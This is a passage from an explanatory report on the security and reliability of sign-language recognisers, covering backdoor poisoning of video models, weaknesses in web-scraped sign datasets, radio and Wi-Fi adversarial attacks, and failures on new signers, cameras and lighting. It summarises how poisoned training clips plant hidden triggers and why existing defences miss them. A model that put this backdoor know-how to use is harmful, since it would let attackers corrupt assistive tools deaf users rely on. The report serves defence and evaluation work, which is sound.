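The Greek collection contains 40,785 clips of single signs, covering 310 glosses. Li and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen glosses to save computation. They altered 20% of the training clips and labeled them all as one target gloss. They then trained four video networks designed for action recognition.

| Model | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training | Attack success rate |
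|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 95.3% | 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Res(2+1)D | 95.6% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| S3D | 95.4% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| I3D | 94.2% | 92.2% | 99.5% |

Both accuracy columns are for clips without the trigger. The researchers consider such losses in accuracy hard for users to notice, but SlowFast's error rate more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.4%. A developer who had a clean model for comparison would probably investigate, but one who had trained only on the poisoned data might think 89.6% accuracy was normal.

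Counting the clips per label would also expose an attack that poisons this many clips. If all the glosses are about equally common, relabelling a fifth of the clips from 49 glosses gives the target gloss nearly ten times as many poisoned clips as genuine ones.

Li and colleagues warn that a tampered system might read "help" as "fine" in an emergency, but this example is hypothetical. Their backdoor turns every triggered sign into the same one, so a message in which every sign carried the trigger would become one word repeated, and a reader would soon notice. They tested only the recognition of isolated signs.

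For translation, they consider it more practical to make the model swap a few words for others, because this could slip misinformation into an otherwise correct sentence. They left this attack for future work, partly because an attacker might not have enough altered examples to teach the model the swap. The Greek collection averages about 130 clips per gloss, so poisoning a fifth of the clips for one gloss would yield at most about 26 examples, compared with roughly a thousand in the experiment.

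All four models take pixels as input. A recogniser that keeps only pose landmarks would discard the faint ripple, unless the ripple consistently shifted the tracked points. Landmark systems are vulnerable to a different trigger, which Zheng and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 on general action data. They changed joint angles so that the skeleton performed a realistic extra movement, and the models learned to treat that movement as the trigger. A person could perform such a movement in front of an ordinary camera. In signing, it might be a touch of the shoulder before a sentence, and a signer unaware of the backdoor could make the same movement by chance.

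### Smaller doses and existing defences

Li and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poisoned data only on UCF-101, a dataset of videos showing 101 kinds of human action. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on SlowFast and Res(2+1)D. With 1%, it succeeded about 80% of the time on Res(2+1)D, but the other models hardly learned the backdoor. The amount needed to attack a sign recogniser may differ. Dropping frames gave little protection, since S3D still produced the attacker's answer for 96.4% of triggered clips when it received 16 frames instead of 32.

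The backdoor also responded to ripples at lower frequencies than those used in training. The researchers attribute this to the corrections that keep pixels within the valid range, because these spread small changes to frequencies the attacker never selected. They suspect the wider range of triggers could make the backdoor easier to detect.

They also tested defences on UCF-101, using SlowFast. Three of the defences try to reconstruct the trigger by searching, for each possible label, for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to many different inputs. If one label needs an unusually small change, it is probably the attacker's target. A score above 2 counts as suspicious. The white square scored 134.1, 13.5 and 7.2 on the three defences, while the spread-out trigger scored 0.1, 1.6 and 0.2, so none of them detected it.

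A fourth method, STRIP, checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends other images into each input and flags the input if the model's prediction changes unusually little. At a setting that wrongly flagged 15% of clean clips, it caught 93.5% of clips with the white square but only 25.7% of those with the spread-out trigger.

Methods for removing a backdoor did little better.

| Treatment of the model | Accuracy on clean clips | Attack success, spread-out trigger | Attack success, white square |
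|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Separating the stages of training | 41.9% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Distilling into a new copy | 75.4% | 86.1% | 98.3% |
| Pruning suspicious neurons | 80.8% | 86.8% | 61.7% |
| Retraining on a reconstructed trigger | 81.0% | 97.9% | 49.3% |

The accuracy column is for the model with the spread-out trigger. Even the white square, one of the oldest triggers, kept at least half its effect after every treatment. These methods therefore seem poorly suited to video in general, and the new trigger accounts for only part of their failure. The researchers also simplified the staged-training method to save computation, which may have weakened it.

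Activation clustering also failed, finding none of the clips with the spread-out trigger, perhaps because so many clips were poisoned. The method sorts the training clips under one label into two groups, according to the model's internal responses, and treats the smaller group as poisoned. Relabelling a fifth of the clips from 100 other actions would leave about twenty poisoned clips for every genuine one under the target label. The poisoned group would then be the larger one, so the method might have flagged the genuine clips instead, whatever the trigger.

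The evidence on older triggers is also mixed. *Look, Listen, and Attack* reports that three defences designed for images failed on video, whereas Li and colleagues found that trigger reconstruction caught most triggers embedded frame by frame. Developers can't assume that a defence that worked on action videos will also work on sign videos.

### Who supplies the training videos

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add clips to the training set. How hard that would be depends on where the clips come from. Translation models need far more signing than a laboratory can record, so developers collect clips from the web.

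*YouTube-SL-25* (Tanzer and Zhang, 2025) describes one such collection, with 3,207 hours of captioned video from 3,072 YouTube channels in more than 25 sign languages. The captions act as labels, so whoever writes them decides what meaning the model learns for each passage of signing.

Three native signers checked individual videos over several months for the older YouTube-ASL, which is part of the collection. That approach was too slow and expensive for dozens of languages, so for the rest, one hearing, non-native signer reviewed channels over four days, sampling several videos from each. Tanzer and Zhang reason that fake interpreters don't usually fill whole channels with nonsense gestures, so there is "not much adversarial content to sift through".

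This is a sensible argument about fake signing, but a poisoner would use real signing. The reviewer would see a fluent signer and well-timed captions, and could easily miss a faint ripple or one wrong word in a language they didn't fully understand.

The reviewer also audited two samples of 100 videos from the newly added material and found few quality problems. A sample of that size is much less informative about poisoning. If 1% of the videos were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them, so the audit could miss the poisoning even if the reviewer could recognise every poisoned video.

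Smaller languages are more exposed because they depend on fewer sources. American Sign Language has 2,523 channels in the collection, but Indian Sign Language has 8 and Pakistani Sign Language has one, which supplies all 581 of its videos. Anyone who ran that channel, or stole its password, could alter every one of those videos.

Videos can also change after the review. Tanzer and Zhang released only a list of video IDs, so each developer has to download their own copy of the videos and captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical (2023)* examined this weakness in collections of web images with text descriptions. Some of the images were on websites whose domain names had expired, so an attacker could buy those names and serve new images to anyone who downloaded the collection later. On YouTube, a channel owner could do something similar by editing the captions. Poisoned videos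 could also enter the dataset as new uploads from a trusted channel, since Tanzer and Zhang added newer videos from accepted channels in May 2024 with only light manual review.

### Checks on data, labels and finished models

A developer can fairly easily keep changes made between review and download out of the training data. They can save a copy of each video and its captions at the time of review, record a cryptographic fingerprint of both, and train only on files that still match. They can also record who uploaded each video and limit how much any one channel contributes. Fingerprints detect only later changes, however, so the original review still has to catch any poison that was there from the start.

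Fluent signers can check the labels in a collection of isolated signs by naming a sample of clips without seeing the labels. Suppose an attacker poisoned 1% of the clips in a collection of 50 equally common glosses. About a third of the clips under the target label would show a different sign. If signers checked ten clips per gloss, 500 in all, they would have less than a 2% chance of missing every poisoned clip. Three or four errors under one label would also stand out from ordinary labelling mistakes.

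Captions are harder to check because one signed sentence can have many correct translations. A reviewer has to understand the whole passage to know whether "fine" should have been "help". Developers could focus their checks on captions containing words that would be dangerous to get wrong, such as those about emergencies, medicines or consent.

Label checks can't catch a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to clips that really show the target sign. Every label is then correct. Detecting such an attack requires a comparison between the suspect clips and trusted ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, developed a method for images that works as follows:

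1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its internal description of each image as a list of numbers, h.
2. Find the weighted average of trusted images with the same label that comes closest to h.
3. Subtract this average from h. The remainder is whatever the trusted images can't explain.
4. Look for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction, and flag the images that lie far along it.

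The last step matters because an unusual but genuine image can also leave a large remainder, but poisoned images share a trigger, so their remainders tend to resemble one another. Across twelve attacks, including four clean-label ones, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the models, average attack success fell below 1%.

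Yang and colleagues used 30 trusted images per class and assumed that the attacker had a single target class. A similar check on 50 glosses would need 1,500 trusted clips, which a small team of signers could probably verify. A vocabulary of 2,000 signs would need 60,000 clips. A translation model has no fixed classes, so a developer would first have to find another way to group comparable passages.

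Developers cannot always inspect the training data, because many start from a model that somebody else has trained. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) notes that an attacker can release a model that already contains a backdoor. The developer then has to search the model for a trigger, watch its inputs during use, or try to remove any backdoor by training the model further on trusted data.

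Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, tested such a removal method on action videos. They set aside 5% of the clips in each class as trusted data and blended pairs of these clips, along with their labels. They used the blends to adjust how strongly each neuron contributed, without changing the underlying weights. On UCF-101, attack success fell from 81.3% to 13.3%, and accuracy on clean clips fell from 75.6% to 71.2%. On HMDB51, another set of action videos, attack success fell from 80.2% to 9.4% and accuracy from 45.0% to 40.8%. The trigger was a small patch in each frame, so the method might do worse against a trigger spread over time.

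Newer detectors also perform poorly on video. *BadAction* (2026) planted backdoors in models that generate interactive video, then tested two existing detectors on 100 backdoored and 100 clean samples. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one detector caught half of the backdoored samples and the other caught 18%. Both detectors came from earlier work on image-style generators, and the result again suggests that such tools transfer poorly to triggers involving movement, although video generation is a different task from recognition.

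Published success rates for defences may be too optimistic even for still images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Researchers had tested only about 58% of the defences against an attacker who adapts to them. In new experiments on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs, Metasift was the only defence that blocked the attacks and kept the models useful. But on a smaller collection, it reduced accuracy on clean images to below 10% when used against a subtle clean-label attack.

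Because the results are so uneven, developers shouldn't rely on any single method. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends combining data cleaning, protective training, inspection of the finished model and checks during use, then testing the combination against an attacker who knows about it. It also says that video needs defences that take time into account. For sign recognition, that means examining sequences of frames and planting several kinds of test trigger, including a ripple over time and a performed gesture, to see which ones the defences miss.

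The tests should also measure how the cleaning affects recognition of ordinary signing. A loss of four percentage points in average accuracy could be spread thinly over the whole vocabulary or fall mainly on a few minimal pairs. Developers should compare results for each sign before and after the cleaning, and have signers check the signs that the model recognizes less accurately afterward.

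## Gloves, muscle sensors and radio: attacks on systems without cameras

Some sign-language recognisers work without a camera. Gloves and armbands take readings from the hand or forearm, while Wi-Fi and radar sense movement from a distance without recording anyone's face, which makes them attractive for bedrooms and hospitals. The wires, antennas and wireless links in these systems can pick up interference, although a poster behind the signer can't fool them. Researchers have tested such attacks mostly on small sets of hand gestures or everyday activities, and only one of the attack studies below, on Wi-Fi sensing, used signs.

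### How movement becomes a signal

A data glove measures the hand directly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Static Sign Language Recognition Method Enhanced with Self-Attention Mechanisms*, built one with a bend sensor for each finger and a motion sensor for the hand's orientation. Each reading contains five bend values and three angles. A slipped sensor can change the values the glove records, and someone who controls its wireless link could change them on the way to the recogniser.

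A muscle-signal armband uses muscle activity in the forearm to estimate what the hand is doing. Contracting muscles produce voltages of up to a few millivolts on the skin. Electrodes pick these up and an amplifier enlarges them, along with any stray voltage that enters before the amplifier.

Wi-Fi sensing requires no worn device. A transmitter sends packets, and a receiver measures the signal's strength and phase in many narrow frequency bands. Because the signal bounces off walls, furniture and people, a moving hand changes what the receiver measures. Anything else that moves also changes it, and a second transmitter can add its own signal.

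Radar sends out a signal and analyses the echo. In the type most common in sensing research, as Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, explain, the signal rises steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns from distance d, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two is

f = 2dS/c,

where S is how fast the frequency rises and c is the speed of light. If the frequency rises by 100 MHz per microsecond, a hand 60 cm away produces a difference of 400 kHz. Moving the hand 3 cm further away raises this to 420 kHz. Changes between successive sweeps give the hand's speed, and comparing several antennas gives its direction. An attacker can drown the echo in noise or send a false echo, which the radar would read as an object at another distance.

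### Radio interference with a muscle-signal armband

Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, tested whether a nearby radio transmitter could make an armband's recogniser misread gestures. The recogniser used signals from the Myo armband, a consumer product with eight electrodes, to distinguish a fist, an open palm, four wrist movements and a resting hand. None of these was a sign from a sign language. Without interference, accuracy was 97.8%.

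The attack exploits two weaknesses of inexpensive electronics. Unshielded wiring acts as an antenna, and an imperfect amplifier converts part of a fast radio signal into a slow voltage that mixes with the muscle signal. An earlier attack, Brain-Hack, used the same effect to swamp the readings of brain-wave sensors. Muscle signals are 100 to 1,000 times stronger than brain waves, so Xie used a weaker disturbance designed to push this recogniser towards a mistake. The attacker can't know exactly when the wearer will move, so the disturbance stayed constant over time. Designing it required white-box access to the recogniser.

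Xie ran the tests in an unobstructed room measuring 5 by 5 metres. The transmitter's power was similar to that of ordinary Bluetooth devices.

| Distance | Power | Accuracy with designed interference | Accuracy with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 milliwatt | 58.3% | 75.2% |
| 3 m | 1 milliwatt | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| 1 m | 10 milliwatts | 38.2% | 63.0% |

At 5 metres and 1 milliwatt, accuracy recovered to 93.8%. At 1 metre, the error rate was 41.7% when the antenna faced the armband and 21.8% when it pointed the opposite way.

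Random noise at 1 metre and 1 milliwatt reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, more than half of the 39.5-point reduction from the designed signal. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a conversation would therefore gain fairly little from studying the recogniser. Studying it is more useful for causing a particular error, because the designed signal produced the attacker's chosen gesture about 25% of the time, compared with 1% for noise.

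Other researchers should repeat these measurements, because some published figures conflict. Xie puts the disturbance at 1 to 10% of the muscle signal's amplitude, but also reports a signal-to-disturbance ratio of 10 to 20 decibels, which corresponds to about 10 to 32% of the amplitude. A disturbance in the higher range would be easier to detect.

Xie proposes shielding the armband, monitoring it for unusual signals and using adversarial training, but tested none of these defences. Shielding could block the armband's own Bluetooth link, and a monitor would have to distinguish interference from natural variation in muscle activity. Xie also suggests combining the muscle signal with motion-sensor data. This might help, since the attack affected only the muscle signal, but an attacker could try to interfere with both.

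### Wi-Fi: strong attacks on paper

In *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mainly used SignFi, a dataset of Wi-Fi recordings of 276 signs. Their recogniser normally identified these signs with 98.6% accuracy. They edited the recogniser's input digitally instead of transmitting anything, and describe this as the worst case because it avoids the distortions of a real radio path.

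With white-box access, the best attacks caused a wrong answer about 90% of the time. The added disturbance had 1/2,000 of the signal's power, and random noise of the same power had no effect. On a second dataset of six gestures, such as clapping and sweeping, a slightly stronger disturbance produced the attacker's chosen label 78.8% of the time.

A black-box attack also worked, succeeding 89 to 95% of the time, though it needed 40 times as much power as the white-box attacks. The attacker knew which signs the recogniser covered but had no access to the model or its inputs. The researchers trained a substitute model on recordings from a different room and computed one disturbance to add to every input.

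But ordinary use could do just as much damage as an attack. A model trained on recordings from the home scored 9% in the laboratory, and one trained in the laboratory scored 7.8% at home. Moving this recogniser to another room without retraining would make it nearly useless.

The researchers compared adversarial training with randomised smoothing, a defence that uses noisy copies of the input, like the one Zheng and colleagues used for skeletons. The next table gives attack success rates on SignFi at the white-box power level. DeepFool is an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

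| Defence | One-step attack | Iterated attack | DeepFool | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61–64% | 86–90% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Training on one-step attacks | 6% | 14.8% | 74.9% | 93.1% |
| Training on iterated attacks | 8% | 13.6% | 45.6% | 86.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 7% | 29.1% | 13.8% | 98.8% |

Adversarial training worked well against the kinds of attack used in training, but much less well against DeepFool. Training on iterated attacks with five times the power also reduced accuracy on unaltered signs to 0.22%, no better than guessing among 276 signs.

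Smoothing looks like the better choice because it preserved ordinary accuracy and gave more even protection. It can also abstain when no answer is clearly ahead, which would let a communication app prompt the signer to repeat. The paper doesn't report how often smoothing abstained, so the inconvenience to signers is unknown. Smoothing gave a mathematical guarantee for 70.1% of the test samples, but only against disturbances with up to a tenth of the power used in the table.

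Attacks would probably succeed less often with real radio signals. A digital attack can alter one frequency at one instant without changing those around it, but a transmitter can't. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) imposed limits of this kind on attacks against systems that recognise everyday activities. Average white-box success fell from 75.4% to 19.3% on data from everyday environments, and from 53.5% to 27.1% on laboratory data. These attacks were also digital, so the limits only approximate a real transmission.

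The results also suggest that smoothing has limits. When disturbances had a tenth of the signal's power, 200 times the level in the table, smoothed models were only 22.5% accurate on the everyday data and 28.6% accurate on the laboratory data. But a disturbance that strong should be easier to notice.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite WiAdv, a 2022 attack that used radio equipment to fake gestures over the air. Yin, Zhang and colleagues object that WiAdv had to query the victim's model frequently, which an attacker may not be able to do.

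### A badly fitted glove is a different problem

Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested their glove with simulated errors rather than attacks. Twenty volunteers held 36 hand poses for the letters and digits of ASL. The researchers then added random errors to the test data to imitate people who form the poses inexactly.

Accuracy fell from 99.52% in the standard test to 98.63% with angular errors of up to 9 degrees, 86.33% at 9 to 18 degrees, 66.72% at 18 to 27 degrees and 45.63% at 27 to 36 degrees. Even the standard figure is probably optimistic. The researchers used an instrument to make everyone's finger angles match, took 20 samples from each held pose, and split the samples randomly between training and testing. Many test samples therefore came from the same person holding the same pose as in the training data.

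Random errors also simulate a badly fitting glove poorly. A glove that is too large might consistently make the index finger seem 12 degrees straighter than it is. The wearer could correct much of this error by calibrating the glove, which involves holding a flat hand and then a fist while the software adjusts its scale. Calibration can't remove random errors because they change from one reading to the next.

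An attacker would choose the errors that do the most harm. In the two-input toy recogniser described earlier, sign A scored 0.30, and any score below zero meant sign B. An error of 0.10 in each input can go up or down, and only one of the four combinations changes the answer. Random errors of that size would cause a mistake a quarter of the time, while an attacker could cause one every time. The glove's 86.33% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it would be if someone deliberately altered each reading by 9 to 18 degrees.

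### What a glove leaves out

A glove that read the fingers perfectly would still capture only part of a sign language. Bend sensors and a gyroscope don't measure where the hand is relative to the face, so the ASL signs UGLY and DRY could look identical. "Are you ready?" and "You are ready" would also look the same, because a glove can't detect raised eyebrows. It also misses headshakes, mouth movements and shoulder turns, and without position tracking it can't follow signs that refer to places in the signing space.

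Adding a second glove would help with two-handed signs but wouldn't capture the signer's face. The experiment's 36 poses, which represent letters and digits, are even further from a full language. The researchers treated all 26 letters as still poses, although ASL signers draw J and Z in the air. High accuracy on this task is evidence that a glove can read held handshapes, which may be useful for fingerspelling practice, but not that it can translate a conversation.

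### Radar for medical signs

Patients may not want their consultations filmed, which gives researchers a practical reason to avoid cameras in health care. A misread sign there could affect treatment. The SignEval 2026 research competition included a radar-only track based on Italian Sign Language recordings made for communication between patients and doctors. Each clip contained one sign, and the system had to choose among 100 medical signs and 26 letters (Hasanaath, Mineo and colleagues, 2026, *SignEval 2026 Challenges Results*). Entrants received only maps of how the radar echoes at different distances changed over time.

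The winning team, AI4Good, reached 93.10% accuracy on the hidden test by combining 83 models. Capybara came second with 91.68%. The best previously published result with the same kind of radar data was 81.6%. Systems that combined video with radar had reached 99.8% on the same collection, though under different test conditions.

The winning result is impressive for a sensor that records no images, but it still amounts to about one error in 14 signs. If errors were independent, about half of ten-sign messages would contain at least one mistake. The organisers also split the data by recording session rather than by signer, so the same people may appear in both training and testing, and the system could be less accurate for new patients.

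The competition didn't test attacks. The closest evidence comes from *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021), in which Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues digitally attacked radar recognisers of six gestures, including swipes and a raised thumb. Both white-box and black-box attacks worked. One attack changed only the filler frames added to bring short recordings up to a standard length. Medical-sign recognisers that pad their clips might share this weakness, and developers can check for it by altering the padding.

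The success rates are less likely to carry over. With 126 signs instead of six gestures, some signs will produce very similar echoes, so it may be easier to cause an error but harder to force a particular one, especially between signs with quite different movements. To test this, researchers would have to transmit interference while fluent signers produce the medical signs, and record how often the system fails and which signs it confuses.

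## New signers, lighting and camera angles

Distribution shift alone, such as a new signer or camera angle, can make sign-language systems fail badly. Almost all the evidence on these failures comes from sign data, unlike most of the evidence on attacks.

### Testing on people the model has never seen

PHOENIX14T, a standard benchmark for sign-language translation, contains about 8,250 clips of German Sign Language from televised weather forecasts. The clips show nine interpreters in total, and the usual split puts the same people in the training and test sets. A model can therefore score higher by learning how these particular people sign.

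Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, divided the clips by signer instead. In each of nine rounds, or folds, they tested on one signer's clips, used a second signer's clips to monitor training, and trained on the other seven. They did this for three models that translate video directly into text, each with its original settings. The table gives BLEU scores.

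| Test signer | Test clips | GFSLT-VLP | GASLT | SignCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,191 | 6.65 | 7.94 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 95 | 8.49 | 8.89 | 4.65 |
| 3 | 683 | 10.02 | 10.19 | 4.81 |
| 4 | 1,207 | 13.70 | 11.02 | 4.22 |
| 5 | 1,933 | 11.90 | 9.79 | 3.66 |
| 6 | 47 | 17.30 | 12.65 | 5.43 |
| 7 | 866 | 9.19 | 8.26 | 3.05 |
| 8 | 966 | 3.59 | 10.07 | 4.40 |
| 9 | 269 | 13.95 | 13.38 | 4.79 |
| Mean of the nine | | 10.53 | 10.24 | 4.18 |
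| Usual split | 642 | 21.44 | 15.74 | 22.74 |

On average, GFSLT-VLP lost about half its usual score, GASLT a third and SignCL four fifths. The paper's abstract gives lower scores of 3.59, 8.26 and 3.66, but each comes from a single signer, and the signer differs for each model. The averages across signers are a fairer summary, although they give signer 6, with 47 clips, as much weight as signer 1, with 2,191. Weighting GFSLT-VLP's scores by the number of clips lowers its average to about 9.4.

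Some folds also had fewer training clips. Holding out signer 1 left 5,100, compared with 7,096 in the usual split. But holding out signer 9 left 7,893, and all three models still scored below their usual results, so a shortage of training data can't explain the whole drop in scores.

SignCL's collapse is harder to interpret. For nearly every clip of signer 1, it produced an announcement of the forecast for Saturday 29 November. This could happen because the model fails on new signers or because its training went wrong. The usual-split scores for GFSLT-VLP and GASLT are identical to those other researchers list, so they are probably published figures and not new runs. If SignCL's usual-split score is also a published figure, the retrained model may never have worked on familiar signers either. Artiaga and colleagues write in an appendix that SignCL significantly outperformed the other two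 models on new signers, but their scores show the opposite. GASLT's smaller fall is better evidence of the effect of new signers, because its output varied from clip to clip and its scores were fairly steady across signers.

A signer who is difficult for one model may not be difficult for another, so a developer can't reuse one list of difficult signers for every model. On Signer 8's clips, GFSLT-VLP scored 3.59 and often produced the same announcement whatever the interpreter had signed. GASLT scored 10.07 on the same clips, close to its average, so the signing was not unusually hard to read.

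Isolated recognition has the same problem. In *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language*, Ingimundarson, Þorvaldsdóttir and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 22 signs. It identified 16 of 22 clips when most of the signers had also recorded a training clip of the same sign, but only 11 of 22 when none had. Training first on a large ASL collection raised the second result to 16. These results are only suggestive because the test was so small, but the gain makes sense, since the ASL collection added 52 people.

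### When the sentences are not new

Holding out signers is not enough if the test sentences also appear in training. This overlap hardly matters on PHOENIX14T, where it affects only 1 to 3% of the distinct test sentences in each fold. But in CSL-Daily, a Chinese collection that Artiaga and colleagues divided in the same way, at least 98% of the test sentences also appear in training in nine of the ten folds, and 93% do in the tenth. The makers of CSL-Daily recorded ten people in a studio, and several of them signed the same sentences.

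SignCL scored between 35 and 80 on CSL-Daily across the five folds with results, compared with 22.62 on the usual split. Testing on new signers is unlikely to have made the task easier, so the model probably matched each clip to a sentence it had memorised. GASLT averaged 3.63, below its usual 4.07, but it reproduced word for word a sentence about living things needing water and air, which five people had signed for the collection. Most sentences in a conversation are new, so a score based on recall is a poor guide to how an assistive app would perform.

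Artiaga and colleagues recommend separating sentences as well as signers, which means discarding a lot of data. Suppose ten people each sign the same 100 sentences, making 1,000 clips. If the tester holds out one person and ten sentences, the test set is that person's ten clips of those sentences. The other nine people's clips of the other 90 sentences leave 810 for training. The tester has to discard the remaining 180 clips because each shares a signer or a sentence with the test set. Giving the test signers sentences that nobody else signs wastes less data, but this has to be planned before recording.

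### Changing the camera and the light

A new signer differs from those in the training data in looks, signing style and often clothing, so a test on held-out signers can't show which difference caused a failure. *SignNet-1M* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these factors by editing existing videos. The researchers built a three-dimensional figure of each signer, gave it the original movements and rendered it from new viewpoints. The camera turned by up to 30 degrees sideways or 25 degrees up or down, moved closer or further away, or travelled during the clip. In other clips, they changed the background and matched the lighting to it, or replaced the signer's body with another person's. They also added common defects such as blur, compression and dropped frames.

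They tested models trained on ordinary PHOENIX14T clips, then trained the same models on edited clips and tested them again.

| Model | Original clips | Edited clips | Edited clips, after training on edited clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaMo | 22.49 | 7.81 | 18.98 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 1.26 | 14.95 |
| FPT4SLT | 19.18 | 7.25 | 18.72 |

The models lost 11.9 to 14.7 BLEU points on edited clips, and training on such clips recovered 76 to 96% of the loss. A continuous recogniser's word error rate rose from 22.2% to 51.5% on edited clips, and training on them reduced it to 28.2%.

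He and colleagues also graded the clips by severity, from level 1 to level 10. For camera changes, higher levels mean larger angles and stronger zoom. For light, they compared each edited clip with its original and calculated

severity = 0.7 × (change in brightness) + 0.3 × (change in colour),

measuring both changes on the signer's body and scaling them to a common range.

The graded results make it unclear how much of the loss the camera caused. SpaMo scored 22.49 on the original clips, 8.31 at the mildest camera level and 6.94 at the most severe. The camera had barely moved at the mildest level, yet the score had already dropped 14 points, so traces of the rendering, or the added blur and dropped frames, probably caused most of the loss. Lighting had a clearer effect, with scores falling from 7.02 to 2.96, but even the mildest level was 15 points below the original. These figures therefore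 can't predict how far the score would fall if a signer propped a phone at a 30-degree angle.

If editing traces caused much of the loss, training on edited clips may partly have taught the models to ignore those traces. But the training also helped on unedited video. SpaMo's score on the original test clips rose from 22.49 to 27.78 on PHOENIX14T and from 10.11 to 18.48 on How2Sign, an ASL collection, though only from 20.55 to 20.93 on CSL-Daily. The PHOENIX14T gain was measured on the usual split, where the test signers also appear in the training data, so it doesn't show that the training helps with new signers.

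Fourteen native ASL signers checked whether the edited clips kept their meaning. They accepted more than 99% of those with a new camera position, background or defect, and 94.8% of those with another person's body. They compared each edited clip with its source, which is easier than understanding the edited clip on its own. They checked only ASL, so nobody confirmed that the German clips behind the 12-to-15-point losses kept their meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that large camera changes can spoil fine hand detail. As with attacked skeletons, some edited clips may no longer show the original sign.

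### Two conflicting results on backgrounds

A second 2026 experiment found almost no loss in translation score. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *VTaMo*, edited the whole How2Sign test set with an image generator that kept the positions of the signer's hands and body. They put the signers in a park or a kitchen, or gave them a different body or different clothes. VTaMo, their translation model, scored 18.47 on the original clips. Its score fell most with the kitchen background, by 0.42 points, and fell by 0.05 with new clothes.

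The results conflict less when both models are tested on the same dataset. He and colleagues also tested SpaMo on How2Sign, where its starting score was much lower, so it had fewer points to lose.

| Change to the How2Sign clips | SpaMo in the SignNet-1M tests | VTaMo in its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.11 | 18.47 |
| Another person's body | 8.67 (−14%) | 18.14 (−2%) |
| New background | 3.28 (−68%) | 18.05 to 18.26 (−1 to −2%) |
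| New camera position | 6.09 (−40%) | not tested |
| Blur, compression, dropped frames and similar | 2.51 (−75%) | not tested |

The two changes that Hu and colleagues left out, camera position and image defects, lowered SpaMo's score by 40% and 75% respectively. The findings on backgrounds conflict, but those on another person's body conflict less than the headline figures suggest.

The edits may have differed in strength. The SignNet-1M method relit the signer to suit the new scene, while Hu and colleagues do not report how much brightness or colour changed. Different editing tools also leave different traces. Both models use visual features from CLIP, a general image model, and generate text with the same language model, but VTaMo's training also matches stretches of video to individual words and lets irrelevant frames match no word. Hu and colleagues conclude that their model relies on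 the signing rather than the scene, which this training could explain. However, they ran each test only once and tried no other model on their edited clips.

Running both models on both sets of clips would settle most of this. The two papers share four authors and a backer, ChatSign Technology, so the researchers probably have everything they need for the test.

Both editing methods change the signer's appearance but keep the original person's movements, including their speed, rhythm and way of forming each handshape. A real new signer would also move differently, and that difference matters more than appearance. VTaMo's small losses are evidence that one model tolerates a change of appearance, but it could still fail on people who sign differently. The small losses are therefore compatible with the large ones that Artiaga and colleagues measured.

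### When the tracker loses a hand

Systems that keep only pose landmarks, like SL2T, discard clothes and backgrounds before translation begins, but they depend on a tracker that may lose or misplace a hand. *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (O'Brien, Sant and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the choice of tracker by training the same translation system on PHOENIX14T with landmarks from eight trackers. BLEU ranged from 9.4 with OpenPifPaf to 11.7 with SDPose. MediaPipe, the usual choice in sign research, scored 10.3.

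In a sample of 20 PHOENIX14T videos, MediaPipe lost the left hand in 20% of the frames with signing and the right hand in 24%. It lost both in 9%, and so at least one in about 35%. When MediaPipe loses a hand, it loses all of that hand's points, and the translation system receives zeros in their place.

Hands often hide each other in signing, so O'Brien and colleagues also examined 15 signs in which one hand or arm covered the other, using sharper videos of deaf signers. Sapiens, a large and slow tracker, followed all 15 correctly, while MediaPipe followed 11, SDPose 7 and OpenPifPaf 1. SMPLest-X got none right, although it always reported two hands. SDPose and another tracker sometimes showed fingers bent backwards.

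For a communication app, a tracker that outputs a wrong handshape is worse than one that misses the hand. The app can count the frames without a hand and ask the signer to repeat the sentence, but it gets no warning when a plausible hand has the wrong shape. Choosing the most accurate tracker won't solve this on a phone because it would run too slowly. Without a graphics processor, Sapiens needed about 25 seconds per frame and SDPose about 14.

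Smooth tracking does not guarantee accuracy. SMPLest-X produced some of the steadiest landmarks, partly because the hands it modelled were unnaturally rigid. Poor video made most trackers shakier. OpenPose's jitter was nearly four times as high on PHOENIX14T as on the sharper videos, which have about five times as many pixels. Differences in signing speed may also have contributed. A security monitor that treated jerky landmarks as a sign of attack would probably raise many false alarms for people with cheap cameras.

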